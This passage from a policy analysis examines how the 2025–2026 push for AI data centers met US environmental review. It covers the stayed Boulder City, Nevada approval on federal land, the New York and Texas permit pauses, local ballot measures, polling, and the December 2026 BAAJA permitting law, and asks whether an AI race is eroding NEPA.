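The race probably affected which projects got help more than it affected the decision to weaken NEPA. Without AI, Trump would probably still have declared an energy emergency and withdrawn the common rules, but he would have had much less reason to offer military land for data centers or add them to FAST-41. Biden was not generally hostile to environmental review, yet he opened federal land to AI companies for national security reasons. His order is therefore stronger evidence of race pressure than Trump's, though it made smaller concessions.

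NEPA became weaker in 2025 while AI companies were trying to build faster, and "early sign of erosion" is accurate in that sense. The phrase is misleading if it means that fear of China was the main cause. The cause matters because rules removed in a party dispute may return when the other party wins, while both parties might keep an exemption they believed was necessary to win a race.

Some of these changes would be easier to reverse than others. A later president could revoke Order 14318 in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order, and could let the energy emergency expire. Restoring common NEPA regulations would take longer, and CEQ's argument that it lacks the power to issue them would help anyone who sued to block them. A company with a signed lease on federal land might keep it under a later president. Seven County would be the hardest to reverse, since only Congress or the Supreme Court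 could change how much judges must defer to agencies under NEPA.

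## 2026: states, voters and an appeals board slow data centers

Trump's 2025 data-center order told agencies to offer federal land to developers. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages about 245 million acres for the Interior Department, approved the first data center on its land. The site was about 80 acres of desert within the city limits of Boulder City, Nevada. BLM described the approval as consistent with the order in its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026). About ten weeks later, an Interior Department judge stopped the project. Elsewhere that year, governors and voters delayed data centers without relying on federal law.

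### Boulder City's two applications

The developer, Townsite Solar 2, belongs to a Houston hedge fund that invests in energy. In 2023 BLM gave it permission to build a small solar plant on the federal site. It later decided to build a data center instead and asked for land from both BLM and Boulder City, which owned another site nearby.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | BLM approves the solar plant, relying on an environmental assessment |
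| January 2025 | By its own account, the developer proposes a data center to both BLM and the city |
| Late May 2026 | The city's planning commission recommends refusing the project on city land |
| 26 June | BLM approves the project on federal land |
| Late July | The city and environmental groups appeal |
| 1 September | The Interior Department's appeals board stays the approval |
| 21 September | BLM asks the board to cancel the approval and return the case |
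| October | The approval ends without a final ruling |
| Early December | BLM is studying the project again |

The planning commission rejected the proposal after more than three hours of public opposition, according to KTNV's *Boulder City planning commission rejects AI data center proposal*. The developer then withdrew its application to the city. It had been pursuing a federal site since at least six months before the vote. The developer told KTNV that it had applied to both governments at once, and the environmental groups' appeal, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026), dates a revised federal application to November 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026) instead describes the developer turning to federal land only after the commission's vote. BLM did not ask for public comment while it considered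 the federal application, and residents fought only the city application, which was the one they knew about.

BLM also did no new environmental assessment. It used a form called a determination of NEPA adequacy, which lets the agency rely on an earlier study if the new project is substantially the same as the old one. BLM reasoned that the solar plant and the data center had the same parent company, location and access roads, and that both were industrial. Their effects were very different:

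| | Solar plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generates up to 19 megawatts | Uses 167 megawatts |
| Battery storage | Up to 35 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Water for construction | About 25 acre-feet | More than 560 acre-feet |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |

The groups' figure of 560 acre-feet is probably too high, because it assumes builders would use the maximum of 500,000 gallons every day for a year. But even a quarter of that figure would be more than five times what BLM had studied.

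Boulder City also objected to the project. BLM had not consulted the city, whose zoning for the site allowed energy projects but not data centers, according to Utah Public Radio's *This Nevada city is appealing a federally-approved data center* (2026). The data center would use three times as much power as the city and connect to the substation that supplies the city. The city also lost potential revenue, because a lease on city land would have brought in an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes. The developer's last publicly disclosed rent payment to BLM, for the solar project in 2023, was $1,207.67, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*.

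### How the appeals board weighed speed against NEPA

Opponents of a BLM decision can appeal to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, whose judges work for the Interior Department, before or instead of going to court. To decide whether to stay the approval, the board considered who was likely to win the appeal, who would suffer more in the meantime, and what the public interest required.

Judge David Gunter found that the appellants would probably win because the two projects were "fundamentally dissimilar", according to the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*. In the order, he also criticized BLM for describing both construction periods as "12 to 18 months", which hid a 50% increase.

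The developer argued that a stay would damage the project's reputation with investors and might force the company to abandon it. Gunter treated this as a temporary financial loss. He gave more weight to the city's lost revenue and to permanent harm to people who used the desert around the site. In a passage KTNV quoted, he concluded that the public interest in building data centers quickly did not outweigh the benefits of "a thorough and open consideration" of the environmental effects.

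Gunter considered the national priority for AI. *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), by Beatty & Wozniak, an energy law firm that advises developers, explains that the board weighed this priority under the standard it uses for pipelines and oil wells. In the 2008 sonar case, the Supreme Court let the Navy's training outweigh NEPA, but the Navy could name the exercises it needed and the submarines its crews had to learn to find. Townsite claimed only, in its plan, that the United States had a "greater need for artificial intelligence than any other industrialized nation", which would justify any data center in the country.

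The timing also helped the opponents, because the stay came before construction began, whereas the Amchitka judges had only days before the explosion. And Gunter could compare a solar plant with a data center without relying on secret information.

But the ruling was narrow. The board objected to BLM's use of the old study and did not hold that data centers are unsuitable for public land. Three weeks later, BLM asked the board to cancel the approval so it could reconsider the application. The developer did not object, but Boulder City did. The city told KTNV that the motion did not commit BLM to an environmental assessment or public involvement, and that granting it would lift the stay while legal questions were still open (*Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center*, 2026). The city probably wanted a ruling on zoning and consultation that it could use against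 the next application.

BLM withdrew its approval before the board reached a final ruling, according to KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight*. The withdrawal came in October, according to an Arizona Daily Star opinion column, *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*. In December, the developer said BLM was doing more analysis, with a required public comment period.

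BLM may well approve the data center again. Ethan Blevins, a lawyer at the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, told the Boulder City Review that the agency could supplement its study, take comments and "go forward regardless of local opposition". A BLM employee who spoke to KTNV anonymously called the new review "lip service" and expected approval. That is one person's opinion, but NEPA would allow BLM to approve the project. The opponents have won a delay of at least five months and a study that BLM had tried to avoid. Under BAAJA, a court would usually let construction continue during the new study.

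The outcome matters to other towns because BLM had at least 17 applications for data centers in six western states, according to the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group. Representative Dina Titus, a Democrat whose district includes Boulder City, introduced a bill in September that would require a new environmental review whenever a company wants to convert an existing permit on BLM land into one for a data center.

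### New York, Maine and Texas

In May 2026 Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, told reporters she was not considering "a flat-out moratorium" on data centers. In July she imposed one, and by October it was central to her re-election campaign, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). It was the first statewide moratorium in the country.

She had reason to act between those two dates. On 4 June the legislature passed a bill to stop state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). By May, developers had also asked the state's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts of electricity, with more than 8 of those requested in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New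 York* (2026).

Hochul's Executive Order 62, signed on 14 July, is narrower than the legislature's bill. It covers new or expanded data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts and pauses only the permits that the state's Department of Environmental Conservation has discretion to refuse. A project could continue if the department had already declared its application complete, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). The order also exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education.

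The pause would stop the imaginary 500-megawatt data center if its developer chose New York, because its gas plant would need a state air permit. A 45-megawatt data center could go ahead.

The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a general environmental impact statement on the industry, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. Unlike a NEPA review of a single project, New York's study delays every large data center in the state that still needs one of these permits, even those whose own effects might be small.

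Hochul seems to want the industry to stay. In September her office advised local governments to ask developers for at least $1 million in community investment per megawatt, as Reuters reported in CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. For the imaginary data center, that would be at least $500 million. The advice is not binding, but it suggests that New York may end the pause by having developers pay for communities' consent. Some later Interstate highways went ahead on similar terms.

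The order was still in force in late October, and no lawsuit against it seems to have attracted much attention, although a law firm's overview on Mondaq (2026) suggested in July that companies might consider suing. Hochul or a later governor could end the pause quickly because it rests on an executive order.

Maine's legislature passed a bill for a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, before New York acted, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. New York's governor could act without waiting for a bill to become law.

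The Texas case is more surprising because Governor Greg Abbott is a Republican and his state has been one of the fastest places to build. On 14 September he told regulators to penalize data centers that did not disclose how much water they used. A week later he directed the state's environmental agency to stop all permits sought by data centers, according to KTNV. The Los Angeles Times described this as a pause until the state had completed audits. Hochul wanted time to write new rules. Abbott seems to have wanted information and compliance from the industry, so a company that supplied the information might satisfy him fairly quickly.

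By late October, at least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by WXXI News. Most of these proposals may never become law, since considering a ban or moratorium is easier than enacting one, as Maine shows.

### The ballot measures

Voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban on data centers in June. It was probably the first such ban passed by American voters, according to Stimson's *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. The city council had unanimously opposed a planned data center and put the measure on the ballot, even though the project would have paid an estimated $5 million to $7 million a year in taxes. The developer withdrew. Three nearby cities adopted moratoriums, and a fourth, Alhambra, banned data centers when it updated its zoning code, according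 to Governing (2026).

On 3 November, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a preliminary count that Nevada reporter Piper Heath cited in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* The Arizona Daily Star column gives the same numbers and places the contests in ten states. Some of these victories left the law unchanged, because the count includes voters' rejections of measures that would have allowed data centers. Counts for the whole year differ because they also include earlier votes, such as Monterey Park's. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five measures for the year, four to restrict data centers and one to allow them.

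The measures also differ in how much they stop, so the total of 40 is a poor guide to how much construction these votes will prevent. A permanent ban blocks every project until voters or officials repeal it, while a moratorium, like the one that about two-thirds of voters supported in Conneaut, Ohio, expires. A size cap lets smaller projects through and may encourage developers to design buildings just below the limit. A developer with local support can still build under a rule that requires an extra hearing or a public vote.

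Boulder City's vote against data centers did not affect the project that had started the dispute. The City of Boulder City's *Ballot Question 1* asked whether data centers should be "an approved land use" in part of the Eldorado Valley that the city owns. Nearly 71% of voters said no, which left an existing restriction in place but did not apply to BLM's land. Residents complained that the question also left out the city-owned site where Townsite had first wanted to build, according to KTNV's *Boulder City residents won't get to vote on data center approvals*. They had tried to force a separate vote on data centers with a petition but did not collect enough signatures.

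Few voters seem to have changed parties over the issue. Registered Republicans outnumber Democrats in Boulder City by more than two to one, and the city re-elected a mayor who had been open to a data center. It also gave about 67% of its two-party vote to Joe Lombardo, the Republican governor, who lost statewide. Heatmap found the same pattern in other communities fighting data centers. A ballot measure lets people vote against a data center without voting against their party, which may be why these measures did better than the candidates who campaigned on the issue.

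### Polls on data centers

KTNV, CNA, WXXI News and Heath reported these results from late 2026:

| Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, September | Americans | 54% call data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January |
| Pew, September | Americans | 60% would not be comfortable with a new one in their area |
| Reuters/Ipsos, about September | Americans | One in three approve of the fast pace of construction |
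| Siena, August | New York voters | Support for Hochul's moratorium leads by two to one |
| Siena, September | New York voters | 63% would not want one near their part of the state after the moratorium |
| Quinnipiac, October | Likely New York voters | 2% call AI data centers their most important issue |
| Exit poll, November | Nevada voters | 69% oppose a new one in their community |

The wording probably explains some of the differences between the polls. Heatmap's polling, which found 71% opposed, asked people about a data center near their homes, while Pew asked whether they would be comfortable with one in their area. People can be uncomfortable with a data center without opposing it. But a majority was against a local data center in every version of the question.

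Many people hold this view, but fewer hold it strongly. Only 2% of likely voters in New York named data centers as their top issue, while 22% named the economy. In Nevada, a quarter of voters called data centers a crucial factor in their vote, though David Damore, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thought most of them already leaned Democratic. None of these questions involved a choice between a local data center and a lead over China, so we cannot tell from the polls how many voters had considered the race argument and rejected it.

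### Why the race argument persuaded so few

A president who believes in a race can count the benefit of winning for the whole country, while a town council counts mainly what happens to the town. To illustrate the difference with the invented numbers from the earlier worked example, suppose that reviews of 100 gigawatts of data centers created a 1% chance of losing a prize worth $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. Townsite's 167 megawatts would account for about $167 million of that. If all Americans shared that $167 million loss equally, Boulder City's roughly 15,000 residents would together bear about $7,000.

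The planning commission had just recommended turning down a project worth an estimated $2.3 million a year to the city. Even if the prize were a hundred times larger, the residents' share of the loss would be less than a third of one year of that revenue. This comparison understates how much the race might matter to residents, since many also care about their country. But a council could fully believe the country is in an AI race and still have good local reasons to reject a project.

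Local officials also depend on local voters. In Boulder City, liberals and conservatives opposed the project. One resident, Autumn McGrath-Shook, told the Los Angeles Times that she had left the Republican Party over data centers and joined "these crazy libs" to fight this one. Lombardo had signed an agreement with the Trump administration to speed up infrastructure projects, but he said data centers on public land needed community support. In September he ordered developers seeking a state tax break to meet new conditions.

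Others accepted that there was an AI race but doubted that it required this building. Titus told KTNV that the country should remain competitive with China and that "there may be some need for data centers". She wanted them on military bases or the old nuclear test site in Nevada, away from towns. This is probably the hardest view for developers to answer, because they would have to show that their own sites were necessary.

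Many voters may have heard little about an AI race. In August Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", an argument about local prosperity. His warnings about China mostly concerned the regulation of AI itself, and even on that subject industry leaders were more cautious by September. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*. He was writing about AI development, not zoning, but it is harder to tell a town to hurry when the companies are calling for more safeguards.

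None of this explains Gunter's ruling, which applied a law that Congress had not yet changed. He didn't answer to voters or have to worry about electricity bills in Boulder City, and the leaders of his department wanted the project.

### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

Developers and their supporters reply that local refusals only move construction elsewhere. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, accused her of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses". If companies build the same data centers in Ohio or the United Arab Emirates, New York's pause will have slowed construction only in New York.

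Tucson, Arizona, is the clearest example of a project moving. After the city council rejected a proposed data center, the developer revised its plans, went ahead under the county's authority, and was building by late 2026. Townsite also tried to use a different government's land, though it had applied to both governments from the start. Both alternatives were nearby, and neither project moved abroad. As far as is known, the project that Monterey Park stopped did not move abroad either.

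No one seems to have published a count that separates canceled projects from relocated ones. More Than Just Parks, a group that campaigns to protect public land, has mapped more than 2,000 large data centers that are operating, under construction or planned, and hundreds that local opposition has halted or delayed. But that total could include projects that residents stopped in one place and developers built in another. Townsite filed two applications, and if developers often apply for several sites but intend to use only one, a withdrawn application may not mean that the country has lost a data center. Some of the 12 gigawatts of requests in New York may likewise have been for projects that would never have been built there.

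Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supported Hochul's order, which suggests that companies did not see a temporary pause as a reason to leave New York. The group's president called the order "a pretty moderate position". The group was comparing it with the legislature's stricter bill, so it supported the order partly because it preferred the milder option.

Moving also takes time, because a developer has to find land and power again and may meet the same opposition at the next site. Beatty & Wozniak advised companies and lenders to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal when they plan a project on federal land. Townsite first proposed its data center in January 2025, and almost two years later it did not have permission to build on either site.

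## December 2026: Congress narrows federal review and lawsuits

When the appeals board stopped the Boulder City data center in September 2026, four senators were about to publish a bill to rewrite the law that the ruling was based on. Trump signed the bill, BAAJA, on 3 December. It narrows federal review for many kinds of projects, including mines, pipelines and power lines, and limits what opponents can win in court. It also makes new data centers pay for the grid capacity they need.

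### From the SPEED Act to the final votes

Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, had wanted to narrow NEPA for years. On 18 December 2025 the House passed his SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196, with eleven Democrats in favor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025). IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* explains that under the act, a court's only remedy for a NEPA violation was to give the agency 180 days to correct its study while the project continued.

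The SPEED Act also made it harder for an administration to revoke a permit, which would have protected wind farms from the Trump administration. Republicans who opposed offshore wind rebelled and won an exception for permits that the administration had moved to reopen since January 2025, as reported in E&E News' *How Republicans saved the ‘SPEED Act’ from oblivion*. The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind developers, then withdrew its support.

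Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Republicans needed Democratic help. Two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, negotiated privately for more than a year with two Democrats, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich. They introduced BAAJA on 30 September 2026. According to TPR's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026), the Senate skipped committee hearings. It also put the text into a House-passed bill about taxes on damages for sexual abuse. Trump signed the law 64 days after the senators introduced it.

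Many published summaries describe the September text, but the Senate amended it on 18 November. Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) and ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* list these changes, among others:

| Subject | September text | November change |
|---|---|---|
| Federal loans to private projects | Mostly outside NEPA | Projects financed by two transport loan programs stay under NEPA |
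| Earlier studies | Agencies can rely on some state and tribal reviews | Agencies can also use federal work on "a different but similar project" |
| Right to sue | Only for people who commented in detail | The condition does not apply if the comment period came before the law |
| Protection of issued permits | Broader | Only for projects with final approval |
| Historic sites | 30 days to object to an agency's report | 45 days |
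| Data centers | New rules on grid costs | Internet and cable companies are exempt, and data-center permits must be public |

The Senate passed the amended bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wanted to add a ban on data centers on public land, but the ban did not pass. Republicans blocked Merkley's attempt to guarantee votes on his party's amendments, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), while Holland & Knight reports that a deal on amendments collapsed because Merkley and Wyden objected.

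The House passed the Senate's text unchanged on 1 December, by 249 votes to 176. Among Democrats, 46 voted for it and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

### Fewer studies, with less in them

NEPA applies only to a "major federal action", and BAAJA narrows that term. The September text excluded repairs to existing pipelines and private projects whose outcome the government cannot control, according to National Law Review (2026). Sheppard found that the version the Senate passed also exempts certain grid upgrades and gas pipeline improvements within existing corridors. This would help a data center's gas plant if the nearest pipeline only needed more capacity, but a pipeline along a new route would probably still need a study.

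When a project does need a study, the agency has fewer alternatives to consider. It has to consider only not building the project and options that meet the developer's own goals. If a company wants a gas plant, the agency might not have to study whether solar panels and batteries would do less damage.

BAAJA keeps the 2023 time limits for studies and adds deadlines for the steps before and after the studies. Senior officials who cause delays can lose the right to travel away from their posts, and the November amendment clarified that this includes the head of the Army Corps of Engineers. But agencies without enough biologists and lawyers may meet the new deadlines by writing less thorough studies.

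The September text also stopped requiring agencies to ask for public comments on a draft impact statement. People would comment when the agency announced the study, before they could read any of it. The Democrats' list of November changes to NEPA does not mention this change, so it probably survived. Combined with the new limits on who can sue, it could force opponents to object in detail to an analysis the agency had not yet written.

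### What a lawsuit can still achieve

The 150-day limit covers suits under NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, according to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026). The September text also required challengers to show an "actual or imminent" injury that amounts to direct harm, which probably excludes some national groups whose members live far from a project. Most NEPA cases now go straight to the federal appeals court for the region where the project is, which removes one round of litigation.

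The limits on remedies are more important. The SPEED Act would have banned injunctions for NEPA violations, but BAAJA allows preliminary injunctions in limited circumstances, and only for as long as the agency needs to correct its study. Otherwise the remedy is remand without vacatur, which leaves the approval in force. BAAJA also requires judges to give agencies "substantial deference", which the Supreme Court had already required in its 2025 Utah railway case.

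### Wetlands, issued permits and grid costs

The September text treated filling less than two acres of wetland as a minimal effect, which makes more projects eligible for the Army Corps' quick general permit. NRDC described the higher limit as part of the final bill. The QTS expansion in Virginia, which would damage 4.48 acres, would still need an individual permit, but a developer could avoid one by redesigning a campus to fill less than two acres of wetland.

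BAAJA also makes it difficult for agencies to revoke permits. Opponents call these "forever permits". According to Contractor magazine, the September text allowed exceptions for reasons such as fraud and let courts award damages to developers. Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects* reports that the final law protects projects that are operating or under construction. This could stop a president who dislikes wind power from canceling a wind farm, or a later president from closing a gas plant that supplies a data center.

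The rules on grid costs make building a data center more expensive. Before a utility builds the equipment a new data center needs, it must get financial guarantees or contributions from the data center, and it cannot pass the additional cost on to other customers. The contract must also let the utility recover its money if the data center closes early. In the September text, the duty applied to data centers that need at least 20 megawatts. The rules could discourage speculative projects, because a company that applies in five places would have to put up money in each before a utility built anything. They will do less to stop a rich company with a definite plan.

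### A wrong study, before and after the law

Suppose the Bureau of Land Management approves a large data center on federal land, relying on an old environmental assessment of a solar plant. The developer starts building the same day and needs 18 months to finish. Neighbors believe the agency used the wrong study.

| Step | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to sue | Six years | 150 days |
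| Who can sue | Anyone the approval harms | People facing direct harm who, in general, raised the issue in comments |
| First court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Use of the old study | The two projects must be substantially the same | The agency can argue that they are "different but similar" |
| Stopping work during the case | Possible under the test from the Navy sonar case | Possible only in limited circumstances |
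| If the neighbors win | The judge can cancel the approval | The agency corrects its study while work continues |

Suppose the neighbors sue on the last possible day, about five months after the approval, and the court rules for them a year later, in month 17. If the agency then takes the full 180 days that the September text allowed for correcting its study, it finishes in month 23, five months after the data center opens. If the neighbors had sued on the first day, the agency would have finished its corrections in month 18, as construction was ending.

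Under the old law, a ruling in month 12 or month 17 could have stopped the builders before they finished, and an injunction could have stopped them much sooner. The neighbors' legal argument might be just as strong under the new law, since judges could easily decide that a solar plant and a data center are not similar. But winning would no longer give the neighbors much bargaining power with the developer.

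The example assumes that the neighbors had a chance to comment. At Boulder City, BLM never asked for comments on the federal application, and it is unclear how the new condition for suing would work in such a case.

### Whether the limits reach the appeals board

The Interior Department's appeals board, which issued the Boulder City stay, can probably still stay an approval under BAAJA. The board is not a court, and BAAJA's limits on NEPA remedies are in a section headed "Judicial review" in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Lawyers also describe them as limits on courts.

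But BAAJA may weaken the board in other ways. The board must apply NEPA as Congress has amended it, so a developer could now argue that an old study of a "similar" project is good enough. A developer might also argue that a stay violates the law's protection of issued permits. The September text created remedies when agencies "improperly suspend permits", according to Mondaq's *Bipartisan Senate Committee Leaders Release Permitting Reform Text* (2026). Since November that protection has covered only projects with final approval, and an approval that opponents are still appealing is arguably not final. The opponents seem to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on it.

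Opponents could also run out of time to sue while waiting for the board to rule. BLM approved the Boulder City project on 26 June 2026. If a 150-day limit had applied from that date, opponents would have had to sue by 23 November. Anyone who appeals to the board from now on may have to prepare a lawsuit at the same time. The Interior Department also writes the board's procedural rules and could, without asking Congress, make stays harder to get.

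### What states and towns keep

BAAJA does not appear to change local zoning. LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), a page on a legislation-tracking website, mentions no such change in its summary of the final version, and the bill's table of contents lists no section on it. Hochul's pause and Monterey Park's ban therefore remain in force, and voters can still adopt new ones. The imaginary developer with 500 megawatts on private farmland still needs the county's vote and the state's air permit. BAAJA might let that developer avoid an individual wetland permit, but it would make the grid connection more expensive.

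States also keep their power to set conditions on a data center's grid service, and they may gain influence over federal reviews. The bill as introduced let an agency skip its own study if a state or tribal review served the same purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

States lose some power over infrastructure that serves data centers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can now approve more interstate power lines itself. The September text also required a state that refused a water-quality certification to defend the refusal in court with clear and convincing evidence that no reasonable conditions could have solved the problem. That standard is hard to meet, so some states will probably approve projects with conditions instead of refusing them.

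These exceptions are small compared with the powers of the proposed Energy Mobilization Board, which state and local governments helped defeat in 1980. BAAJA left zoning alone, which gave mayors and county boards much less reason to fight it.

### China, climate and electricity prices

At the signing, Trump complained that China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while the United States had built one (Neenan with the Associated Press, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Emily Domenech of the Permitting Council had also invoked China when she asked Congress to limit lawsuits, which it has now done. But Trump did not mention data centers there, and the White House mostly promoted the bill as a way to lower prices and create construction jobs. It claimed that the changes could raise annual economic growth by up to half a percentage point,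 though its earlier growth forecasts for other policies have not come true.

The Democratic votes for the bill are more useful evidence of motive, because it could not have passed without them. In the Senate, 47 Republicans voted yes, far too few to overcome a filibuster. In the House, 203 did, ten short of a majority of those voting. The sponsors of both parties promised cheaper energy, more jobs and responsible growth. Whitehouse said better permitting would help the next Congress find a path to "climate safety", according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Many wind and solar farms are far from cities, and the law makes it easier to build the power lines that would connect them.

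Some of these Democrats may also have been thinking about China. Schumer, who had warned in 2023 that China could leap ahead in AI, was one of the 15 who voted for the bill. But Democrats had good reasons to support it even without an AI race, and Congress had been debating permitting for more than a decade.

AI also contributed through data centers, which increased demand for electricity. Voters blamed them for higher bills, and expensive energy hurt Republicans in the November elections. Members of both parties wanted to show that they were building more power plants and protecting customers, so the same law speeds up construction and charges data centers for the grid. Congress would have faced this pressure even if China had no AI industry.

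Domestic politics also contributed to the hurry at the end. Democrats had just won both chambers and would take control in January, so Republicans had a strong reason to finish before they lost their majorities. Many opponents wanted to wait and negotiate a better deal then.

### The critics and the sponsors' replies

Representative Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called BAAJA "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history". People can still sue, and judges can still find that an agency broke the law, so House Democratic leaders went too far when they said that BAAJA "eliminates judicial review". *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026) makes a more accurate argument, close to Bookbinder's, and adds that NEPA will be hardest to enforce against officials acting in bad faith. Sankar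 writes for Earthjustice, an environmental law group that often sues the government.

Heidi McIntosh, another Earthjustice lawyer, warned in KUNC's *New federal permitting law will have environmental consequences in Colorado* (2026) that protecting issued permits encourages officials to approve projects quickly, whether or not the approvals are lawful. This is plausible because a government that expects to lose the next election can now issue permits that its successor will struggle to cancel, and the shorter deadlines give it more time to issue them before it leaves office.

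Law professor Steve Vladeck objected that Congress was giving the executive branch power that courts could barely review. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, he supported the changes to electricity transmission but thought the next Congress could pass them without the limits on courts. This is probably the strongest argument against the bill's timing, although there was no guarantee that Trump would sign a later deal.

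Native American tribes objected specifically to BAAJA's changes to the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires agencies to consider damage to historic and sacred places. Wesley Furlong of the Native American Rights Fund, a legal organization, told TPR that tribes had heard only rumors of the negotiations over the summer. The November amendment restored some of what tribes had lost, including their review of every finding, but agencies still set the boundaries of a review before consulting them. According to Holland & Knight, negotiators wanted further changes for tribes in another bill before the end of the year.

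Xan Fishman of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, rejected the charge that Congress had rushed, since senators had spent over a year on the text. That does not answer the complaint about access, because tribes and the public had only about seven weeks to read the bill before the Senate passed it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that more than a trillion dollars of funded projects were waiting for permits. Even if the true total is a tenth of that, the delays are costly, but the figure does not show which rules caused them or what damage the reviews prevented.

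Environmentalists also doubted that Trump would use the faster process for wind and solar power. Whitehouse replied that Democrats would oversee the administration rigorously. Hearings can embarrass officials but cannot force them to approve a wind farm. Hunton's *Federal Bipartisan Permitting Legislation Expected to Clear Senate Today* (2026) describes the law's new ways to challenge an agency that delays a decision on an application. These may help wind developers more than hearings would.

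### Whether an ordinary law counts as erosion

In 1973 Congress exempted one Alaskan pipeline from NEPA lawsuits during a fuel shortage. BAAJA covers far more projects, and Congress passed it without declaring an emergency. It combines two of the ways permitting laws can weaken. The narrower definition of a federal action and the 150-day limit narrow the law generally, while the limits on remedies leave NEPA's main duty in place but make it hard to enforce.

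BAAJA counts as erosion because opponents of federally approved projects have less power to delay or block construction than they had in November. One could object that it is reform instead, since elected members of Congress decided that environmental review had become too slow, and they are entitled to change a law from 1970. But even if Congress had good reasons, the opponents still lost power, and that is the test for erosion here.

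The law is much weaker evidence that race pressure erodes permitting laws. Fear of China helped Trump's officials sell the bill and may have won some votes. But the Democrats whose votes were decisive gave other reasons, and the House had passed similar limits a year earlier with little help from them. A Congress that cared mainly about winning an AI race would probably also have tried to override local bans on data centers, which block projects that NEPA doesn't cover. It would have had little reason to impose a new cost on data centers.

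The mixed motives also make the law harder to reverse. An agreement with China that ended the race would remove one argument for BAAJA, but not the arguments about prices, jobs and power lines. The bill's table of contents lists no expiry date. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto a repeal until January 2029. The law will protect any project that receives final approval before then.
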